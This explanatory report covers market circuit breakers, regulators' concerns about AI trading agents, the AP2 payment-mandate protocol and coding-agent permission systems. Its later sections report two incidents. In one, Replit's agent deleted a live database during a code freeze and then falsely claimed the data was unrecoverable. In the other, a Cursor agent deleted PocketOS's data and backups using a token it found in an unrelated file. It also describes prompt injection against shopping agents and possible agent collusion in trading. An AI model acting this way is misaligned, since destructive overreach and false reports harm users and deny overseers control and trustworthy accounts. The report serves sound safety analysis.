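The price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the halts were in the funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying some funds had traded far below the value of their holdings.

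In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the fund halts to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of people willing to take the other side. Halts were more likely in funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 and less likely in heavily traded funds. In the opening minutes, waiting orders near the market price in these funds were more than 90% below normal.

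The bands limit rises as well as falls, and Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund normally worth $48 has fallen to $35, and its band is 10%. Buyers return, but the fund can rise only to $38.50 before it halts. If it reopens each time at the price where it halted, it halts again at $42.35 and $46.59. It therefore spends 15 minutes in halts on its way back to $48, even though buyers were willing to pay that price at the start.

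The market-wide breaker was based on the official S&P 500 index, which understated how far the market had fallen. The index generally used the latest price from the exchange where each company was listed. The New York Stock Exchange opened some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. For example, if companies making up half of an index open 10% lower and the rest have not opened, the index falls only 5%.

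The official index never fell more than 5.2% that day, even though SPY fell 7.8%, so the 7% circuit breaker did not trigger. But a 15-minute halt at 9:35 might have done more harm than good, since prices were about to recover anyway. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* links the late openings to further price swings.

A circuit breaker is a conditional instruction, like a stop-loss order, and it can go wrong for the same reasons. That morning, one rule worked as written but interrupted a recovery, while another missed a fall because its price data was out of date.

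### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, triggering a pause. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. On January 7 the index passed both thresholds again, and the whole session, including the pause, lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

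Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. China's thresholds gave traders a strong reason to rush, because once trading resumed after the 5% halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would shut the market until the next day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows mathematically how such an effect can arise without panic. Its model has two groups of investors who differ in how much they want to hold shares. In a simple version, one group is more optimistic about future dividends and borrows from the other to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the optimists can manage their risk by selling a little whenever the price falls. They can't do this during a halt, and if the price is much lower when trading resumes, they could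 lose everything.

The optimists therefore want to sell shares to repay their loans before a halt. The only possible buyers are the pessimists, who will pay no more than they think the shares are worth.

Suppose a halt comes at $90. Bad news has left the optimists valuing the share at $100 and the pessimists at $90, and the optimists hold 70% of the wealth. Without a breaker, the price would be roughly an average weighted by wealth:

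0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $90 = $97

With a circuit breaker, the optimists sell until they have no debt, the pessimists set the price, and trading stops at $90. The news alone would have left the price $7 above the threshold for a halt.

Investors anticipate this, so the breaker affects prices before they reach the threshold. In the model, it lowers share prices and makes them more volatile from moment to moment, though it narrows their daily range. As the price approaches the threshold, the breaker makes a halt increasingly likely. The basic model assumes that trading does not resume that day, so it describes China's 7% threshold better than a 15-minute pause, which is much less risky for a borrower.

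China's experience is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. The index might have fallen by 7% on both days even without a breaker, because weak economic data had alarmed investors and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On January 11, after the regulator had suspended the breaker, the index fell by about 5% and trading continued to the close. That would be expected if the breaker had been making falls worse, but it is evidence from only one day.

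Studies of individual shares have larger samples. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, used detailed trading records from Taiwan, where shares had daily price limits. Prices clearly accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which matters more in a crash, was weak.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, examined the American single-stock pauses and found that traders behaved differently when they expected one. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price, so they may be useful even though volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

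### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide breaker triggered for the first time under its current thresholds in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the breaker had worked as intended and calmed the market. The group found no significant magnet effect.

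This evidence is more favorable to circuit breakers than China's experience, but it is a weak test of the magnet effect. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on March 16 the index was down 7% one second after trading began. Investors had reacted to news overnight, so there was almost no time to rush to sell as the index neared the threshold. The index approached the threshold during the day only on March 18. The exchanges in the working group were also assessing their own rule.

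The design of a trading halt seems to matter at least as much as whether a market has one. China's index fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening, while the American index never fell to its second threshold after a halt. One likely reason is that the American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, and reaching the second brings only another short pause.

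### The Bank of England's position

Breeden was concerned that AI agents might respond alike to the same prompts or triggers and amplify volatility when markets were already under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from what their users or the public wanted. Regulators would then need to know both whether each firm used its models well and whether the financial system could observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour.

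She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and might need more sophisticated governance and accountability.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* accurately presents the speech as a plan under study, but the idea is at an early stage. Breeden said simulations could explore market-wide breakers and kill switches. She did not suggest what would trigger them, who would control them or which systems they would stop. The simulations could also explore whether developers should build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

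The Bank was under some pressure to show that it was acting. In January 2026, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused it and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. Breeden rejected that description in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

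The Bank's tone was more urgent by the autumn. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and their interactions.

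A breaker designed for AI would be worth having only if it did something existing breakers can't. The 7% threshold already stops AI agents along with everyone else. A halt only for AI agents could act sooner, for example if engineers discovered a fault in a widely used model before prices had fallen far. It might also let people keep trading. Both advantages depend on regulators being able to tell which trading relies on AI.

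### Do AI agents herd?

Traders can sell at the same time because they copy one another or because they independently reach the same conclusion from the same information. Experiments with AI agents suggest that copying is the smaller problem.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. They report that the models relied mainly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than people did. But explicitly guiding the models to make profitable decisions could induce them to herd when following others was the rational choice. A firm that merely tells its agent to seek good returns might therefore change how the agent reacts to other traders.

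*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes a different test, a market game in which traders know an asset's true value, yet human players regularly bid the price far above it before a crash. Some markets contained copies of a single language model and others contained several competing models, with no outside price or market maker to guide them. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value and produced much smaller bubbles than people do.

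The models' strategies also varied less than people's. This does little harm when the correct value is known and the models get it right, but in a real market nobody knows the correct value. If similar models make the same mistake, few traders will take the opposite position. Neither experiment tested what happens when every agent receives the same false news report.

In a simulation by Wharton School researchers, trading programs that did not communicate could still gradually come to manipulate prices by repeatedly responding to one another, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report. A circuit breaker would do little against such collusion, since it need not cause a sudden fall in prices.

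In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, examining how each group interprets information, divides money between investments and responds to constraints over time.

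The comparison should help separate the effects of language models from those of automation in general. If managers with fixed rules sell together just as often, the models are not the main problem. BIS also wants to identify what makes agents act alike, examine how this amplifies stress and test ways to change their behaviour. It plans to publish a report and the basic design of the simulation, but it does not appear to have released any results yet.

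Even good results from Project Logos may not settle how to design a halt, because the project is about how managers allocate a portfolio, while the steepest part of the Flash Crash lasted less than five minutes. A more direct test would run the same simulated shock with and without a breaker, vary how many agents share a model, and count how often the price reaches the threshold. If the agents know about the breaker, they might sell before it triggers, as the borrowers do in Chen and colleagues' model.

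### The case that this is premature

Firms have so far given AI agents little freedom to trade. In her June speech, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. That October, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in British finance. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the use of AI for autonomous trading and execution remained limited.

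Business Quarter gives the survey's figures on agents:

| How firms used AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people controlled | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all uses in finance, not only trading. According to 凤凰网, fewer than a tenth of the firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades.

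Traders do not expect AI agents to replace them soon. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing they are hard to replace, but firms' caution supports their view for now.

The survey is a good reason not to rush into a special halt. It is less reassuring about herding, because agents can make firms act alike even without autonomy. If 50 traders ask similar models whether to sell and each approves the same advice, the market receives the same orders as if the agents had traded on their own. Firms also depend on the same suppliers. In the survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

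### Which orders came from AI?

EU law already requires trading venues to be able to identify which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm generated them, and who was responsible for it. Firms supply this information by flagging their orders. But the flag does not distinguish AI from other software, and the boundary between them is hard to draw.

| How AI contributed | What the order would look like |
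|---|---|
| An AI agent chooses a trade and sends the order | An algorithm's order |
| An AI model scores the news, and a fixed program trades on the score | An algorithm's order |
| An AI model wrote a fixed trading program last year | An algorithm's order |
| An AI agent recommends a sale, and a trader enters it by hand | A person's order |
| A private investor's agent logs in with the investor's password | An ordinary customer's order |

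A regulator could require a separate flag for AI, but it would first have to decide which of these orders to include. A narrow definition would cover only the first row and miss most of the ways firms now use AI. A definition broad enough for all five would include so much trading that halting it would be little different from halting the whole market. Firms would also have to label their own orders honestly, even though the label could prevent them from trading in a crisis. Business Quarter notes that financial institutions themselves will need to establish which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

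Regulators might find it easier to identify models than orders. Each firm could keep a list of the trading systems that depend on a given model, and a regulator could tell firms to switch those systems off if somebody found a serious fault in the model. European firms must already be able to cancel a single algorithm's orders. Instructing firms this way would be too slow for a five-minute crash but could work for a fault that engineers found in advance. A regulator could act faster by having the supplier cut off access to the model, but that would also disable any risk monitoring or customer service that relied on it.

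Stopping only AI agents could also make a fall worse, because it would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose investors want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 70,000, and AI agents account for 60,000 of the sales and 50,000 of the purchases. Halting the agents would leave 40,000 shares for sale and buyers for only 20,000, raising the ratio of shares for sale to shares wanted from about 1.4 to 1 to 2 to 1. Regulators would need to know how much the agents were buying and selling before deciding to stop them.

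Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, suggests preparing by dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. Separate segments would at least allow people to be separated from machines at a calmer time, when firms first apply to trade. The human segment would still need enough people with the money and skill to use it. When firms went back to trading by hand during the Flash Crash, they could follow only some of their usual stocks. A market that had relied on AI agents for years might have fewer people left who could trade by hand.

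## Payment mandates that let AI agents buy without a person present

Financial firms have mostly kept AI agents out of trading decisions, but technology and card companies are building systems that let consumers' agents spend money unattended. One of the best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025. It lets a shopping agent use signed mandates to prove to a shop and a card issuer that its user authorised a purchase.

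The first version of AP2 supported purchases that a person approved at checkout. Google added "Human Not Present" payments in the current version, 0.2, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A user can now sign the conditions for a purchase in advance and let the agent pay later without them, much as an investor leaves a stop-loss order with a broker.

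### Signing at the checkout and signing in advance

Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the user's wallet provider, which holds the card details, and to the companies that process the payment.

When the user is present, the steps in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* are close to ordinary online shopping:

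1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. A screen run by conventional software, not by an AI model, shows the user the exact cart and payment.
3. The user approves both, for example with a fingerprint, which creates the signed mandates.
4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a token, a stand-in for the card number.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and takes the payment.

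A user who will be absent can't approve a finished cart, so the agent drafts conditions and repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain those conditions and identify the one agent that may use them. When the agent later finds a suitable cart, it signs the final "closed" mandates itself and sends them with the open ones.

The shop then checks the goods against the signed conditions, and the wallet provider checks the price and the seller. Conventional software must make these checks. It must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed, and any failed condition blocks the purchase.

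### Two concert tickets for under $200

Suppose a user tells an agent on Wednesday evening, "Get me two tickets for this concert, under $200 in total, as soon as they go on sale. Good seats, please." Sales open at 10 a.m. on Friday.

| Request | What the user signs | Who judges whether the purchase complies |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | A quantity of 2 | The shop's software, exactly |
| This concert | A list of acceptable product codes | The shop's software, exactly, once the agent has chosen the codes |
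| Under $200 in total | A maximum of 19,999 cents | The wallet provider's software, exactly |
| As soon as they go on sale | A time window, such as Friday from 10 to 11 a.m. | Software checks the window, but the agent decides when to buy within it |
| Good seats | Nothing, unless the agent turns it into a list of ticket types | The agent |

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has a similar example, in which the user wants to be close to the main stage. But the protocol matches goods by product code and has no built-in condition for quality. Developers can add conditions, such as "rows A to M", as long as they specify how software should evaluate them.

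In this case the agent decides that "good seats" means the lower tier and puts that ticket type on the list. The user sees "Lower Tier" on the screen and signs. So the agent does much of its interpreting before the sale opens, while the user can still correct it.

On Friday the agent finds two lower-tier tickets at $89 each, with a fee of $9.50 per ticket:

2 × ($89 + $9.50) = $197

The agent signs the closed mandates, every check passes, and the shop takes the money. One seat is in row C and the other in row T, behind a pillar. The user wanted to sit with a friend but never said so, because anyone buying tickets for two friends would have assumed it.

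Even the exact conditions work only if someone enters them correctly. The documentation defines the ceiling on a single payment in cents and the budget for a series of payments in dollars, though one of its examples gives the ceiling as 100.50. If a developer's software copied 19,999 from the first field to the second, a ceiling of $199.99 would become a budget of $19,999. The Citigroup trader made the same kind of mistake by typing a dollar value into a quantity field.

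### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the conditions since someone approved them with a particular key. The open and closed mandates together show which cart the agent chose and under which conditions.

The key may not belong to the user, however. AP2 lets the user sign with a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, but it also lets the company that provides the agent show the conditions on its own screen and sign once the user agrees. If the company signs and the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

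The signature also doesn't prove that the agent understood the request. AP2's FAQ presents signed mandates as the protection against an agent that "hallucinates" and buys the wrong thing. They are good protection when the user has seen the cart, but only partial protection when the user has signed in advance, because the agent wrote the conditions and then chose the cart.

The signature also doesn't show whether a web page misled the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that an AI model treats as an instruction, such as a hidden line telling shopping agents that row T has the best view. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and that every agent is a potential attacker. It relies on checks of the conditions to keep the worst case "strictly bounded". This helps, because a deceived agent can spend $199.99 but can't empty the account.

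That defence has two weak points. First, a malicious page might influence the agent while it is drafting the conditions, for instance by getting it to add an unfamiliar seller to the approved list. The user would then have to notice the name before signing. Second, an agent might use one mandate for two carts at once and spend $394. AP2 forbids this but relies mainly on the agent's own conventional software to prevent it. Wallet providers and card networks may reject the second payment, but AP2 does not require them to.

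### The card networks' schemes

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. American Express followed with a developer kit in April 2026.

Visa announced that consumers would be able to set spending limits and conditions, and that its network would help enforce them. Mastercard has since developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent and AP2 as complementary foundations for a common standard. American Express ties each purchase to a recorded instruction. One of its executives told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that agents can buy only when a cardholder directs them to.

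**Revocation.** Visa's and Mastercard's schemes give the agent a token instead of the card number, so the issuer can cancel the agent's access without replacing the card. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but it does not cover cancelling them through a separate wallet. A user may therefore have to rely on the agent's own app to cancel a mandate.

AP2's main safeguard against forgotten mandates is a short expiry time. Its sample mandates last one hour, but the concert mandate has to last from Wednesday evening to Friday morning. If the user gets tickets from a friend on Thursday and forgets to cancel, the agent will buy two more.

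AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but no procedure for settling them. American Express has promised to cover some agent mistakes itself. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street.

According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply "in the future" to eligible customers whose agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. The specification for registering agents was still under development when the company announced the protection.

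This protection addresses the main gap in a signature, but it works best for errors that appear in the record. American Express can compare the hotel guest's room with the request for quiet, but the record would show no mistake in the concert booking because the user never asked for adjacent seats. Shops may also choose not to send American Express the contents of the cart, in which case it may know that the user paid $197 but not where the seats were. The company will also have to distinguish agents' errors from purchases that customers simply regret.

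Card issuers generally have little information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has released a draft framework for agents' payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let shops, issuers and networks see this information, which they don't routinely share today.

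### How often agents complete purchases

Shoppers use AI far more to choose than to buy. AI-driven traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from the previous year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). But *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reported that agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday.

Early use of Meta's personal agent, Muse, suggests that people will let an agent do more if they keep final approval. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within about six weeks. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200. But *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Muse shows the user the total for approval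 before paying.

Sataua also cited a *Vogue Business* survey in which 31% of respondents said they would let an agent do their shopping if it understood their taste, while 72% said they would not share card details with AI. These answers may change as people get used to agents, but for now they match the sales figures better than they match the forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in agent-led commerce by 2030, which the FIDO Alliance's chief executive cites in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

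### Who bears the loss

Payment law in the US, the EU and the UK depends heavily on whether the user authorised the payment. The table shows who would probably bear the loss on a consumer's card payment.

| What went wrong | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs a mandate on a stolen phone | The card issuer, usually except for the first $50 if the user reports it promptly | The card issuer, usually except for the first €50 or £35 |
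| The agent pays $260 despite a signed ceiling of $200 | Unsettled | Probably the card issuer |
| The agent buys poor seats for $197 | The user | The user |

The $260 payment is hard to classify under US law. For credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards, official guidance on Regulation E says that consumers who give someone their card are liable even if that person exceeds their instructions, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning covers software. If it does, a debit card user could bear the loss even though the agent broke a signed limit.

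Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank has to prove that consent, and a record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough. Here the mandate would help the user by showing that they consented to spend no more than $200.

With the $197 seats, the mandate helps the bank instead. EU and UK law allow refunds of some authorised card payments when the payer had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A payer who signed a mandate with a $200 ceiling would struggle to argue that $197 was higher than they could have expected.

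Rules that protect buyers against sellers don't help much either. American billing-error rules and section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act can protect credit card users when a seller fails to deliver what it promised, but this seller delivered exactly the tickets the agent ordered. That order normally binds the user, as B2C2's dispute with Quoine illustrates. Online shoppers in the EU and UK can usually cancel within 14 days, so a user could return shoes an agent bought by mistake, but this right doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date. A claim against the agent's provider would depend partly on the provider's terms of service.

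EU law also complicates signing in advance. For most online payments, the payer's authentication must be linked to a specific amount and seller, but an open mandate may contain only a spending limit and a list of sellers. An exception covers payments that a seller initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, but it doesn't clearly cover purchases where an agent chooses the seller and the time.

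In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to AI agents. She listed several questions for regulators and standard-setters, including how to assign liability for erroneous purchases and how to prevent incompatible systems. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are already working to connect their schemes (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

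### One consent for many purchases

Breeden was especially concerned with how users can securely consent to multiple transactions. AP2 lets an agent reuse a payment mandate at set intervals or on demand. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep the fridge stocked and signs a limit of $100 per order. The agent could place 30 orders and spend $3,000 without exceeding that limit.

A separate budget would cap total spending, but AP2 makes it optional. The $100 ceiling resembles a limit on each child order, and the budget resembles a parent-order limit, which Citigroup's London desk lacked.

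The agent still can't learn from a budget that the user's needs have changed. Someone who signs a one-year grocery mandate for a family of four may be living alone a few months later. If the mandate expired after three months, the user would have to spend a few minutes each quarter reconsidering it.

### Asking again before payment

The case for confirming every purchase is strongest when the user can't return the goods. Asking takes a few seconds, and a person can notice things nobody thought to write down. The concertgoer would have rejected rows C and T at a glance if the prompt had shown them, but a prompt with only the $197 total would have looked normal.

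Many users want an agent because they can't be present for the purchase. If a concert sells out in four minutes while the user is in an hour-long meeting, an agent that must wait for the user's confirmation won't get tickets. Someone who has to approve every grocery order may also soon stop reading the requests, a problem developers already face with coding agents.

Confirmation is therefore more useful for a purchase that is hard to reverse, or that required the agent to guess, than for a routine order. AP2 allows selective checking, since a shop that can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions can ask the user to come back and approve it. But the shop has little reason to interrupt a sale, and in the concert example its software would find nothing wrong.

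The agent could ask the user instead. Many ticket sellers hold seats in a cart for several minutes, which may be long enough for the user to reply. The user would still have to decide in advance what the agent should do without a reply. Letting the tickets go saves the $197, but a devoted fan might rather sit behind a pillar than miss the concert.

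## Coding agents, approval prompts and enforced permissions

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor reads a program's files, changes them, runs commands and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public API. Developers adopted agents early, so most of the evidence on how people approve an agent's actions comes from them.

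Developers leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Someone who types "fix the login page" doesn't choose the commands the agent then runs, and one of them may delete something.

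### Ways to limit a coding agent

Developers use several kinds of limit, often in combination.

| Limit | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Never touch the live database", in a file the agent reads | Nothing, if the model doesn't follow it |
| List of allowed commands | The agent may run tests without asking | Software that compares each command with the list |
| Approval prompt | "Run this command?" | Software holds the command until a person decides |
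| Isolated workspace, or sandbox | The agent can reach one folder and no websites | The computer refuses access to anything else |
| Automatic approval | A second AI model checks each risky command | Software holds the command until the second model decides |

A list of allowed commands can be much broader than it looks. Someone who lets an agent run any Python program has allowed almost everything, because such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain commands. It puts the share allowing any command at 5%, with another 43% allowing broad tools such as Python.

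A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of individual commands. But somebody has to configure it for each new tool, and a task that needs the internet requires an opening in it, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. Without a sandbox, even the boundaries between folders can be unreliable. Windows junctions make one folder appear inside another, and a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because junctions were mishandled, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

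### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from requests in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was to change. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file named replit.md also contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

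None of these instructions restricted the agent's access. SaaStr had not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. The agent could change that database freely. It ran "npm run db:push", a command developers commonly use to update a database's structure. A filter that looked only for words such as "delete" would have allowed this command.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. The agent apologized for a "catastrophic failure" (Fortune, 2025) and also wrote that it had "panicked". These statements are weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The false statement about recovery mattered more, since Lemkin might have believed it and given up.

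Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but can't change the live database.

Changes to the structure of the test database still reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the new name when asked, Replit deletes the column's data. So the agent can no longer delete live data by itself, but the user can still lose data by approving a change too quickly.

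The fixes protected the data better than the code. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze," Lemkin wrote a few days after the deletion, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Planning mode lets a user talk to the agent without risking changes, but SaaStr doubted that this was a true freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and customer records. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as April 24, 2026.

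PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password or key failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were in the same volume.

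Afterwards the agent quoted one of its rules, prohibiting destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so on a strict reading the rule did not cover a storage volume. Its purpose was clear enough, but written rules often leave out the case that matters. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's software checked that the token was valid and then carried out the agent's command. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if it was made through the company's website. The agent used Railway's programming interface directly, where deletion was immediate. Citigroup had a similar gap in 2022, when a block that would have stopped the mistaken basket applied only to orders sent by another route.

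Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, and Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied on Railway's behalf that customers could limit a token to one project, or even one environment within it, but conceded that Railway had not made this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a token that could change web addresses but not delete data, which is what PocketOS needed.

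The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway kept separate disaster backups. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backups.

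| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in writing only | No changes without permission; a code freeze | No destructive commands; the token was for web addresses |
| Limits the system enforced | None between the agent and the live data | A valid token; a 48-hour delay, but only on the website |
| Limits the system enforced afterwards | The agent can't change live data | A 48-hour delay by either route |

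A supervisor would have had less than nine seconds to notice, decide and act to save PocketOS's database, because the agent needed only one request and Railway carried it out immediately.

### What people do with approval prompts

If either agent's software had held the damaging command for approval, someone could have refused it. But Claude Code users accept nearly all approval prompts, 93% by Anthropic's first figure and 97% by the one it reported in August 2026.

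These rates don't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may read plans more closely, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a request to run some tests gives them little to disagree with.

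Anthropic also ran a controlled test, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

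The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so developers with their own data at stake may be more careful. Testers who click quickly may also have seen more prompts, which might explain some of the decline. Still, even at the early rate of 17%, about five in six testers approved a command they should have refused.

The prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often review prevents damage.

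For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said they considered an action's risk, its scope and whether it suited the task, but time pressure and trust also affected how closely they looked at it. The researchers warn developers of permission systems against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

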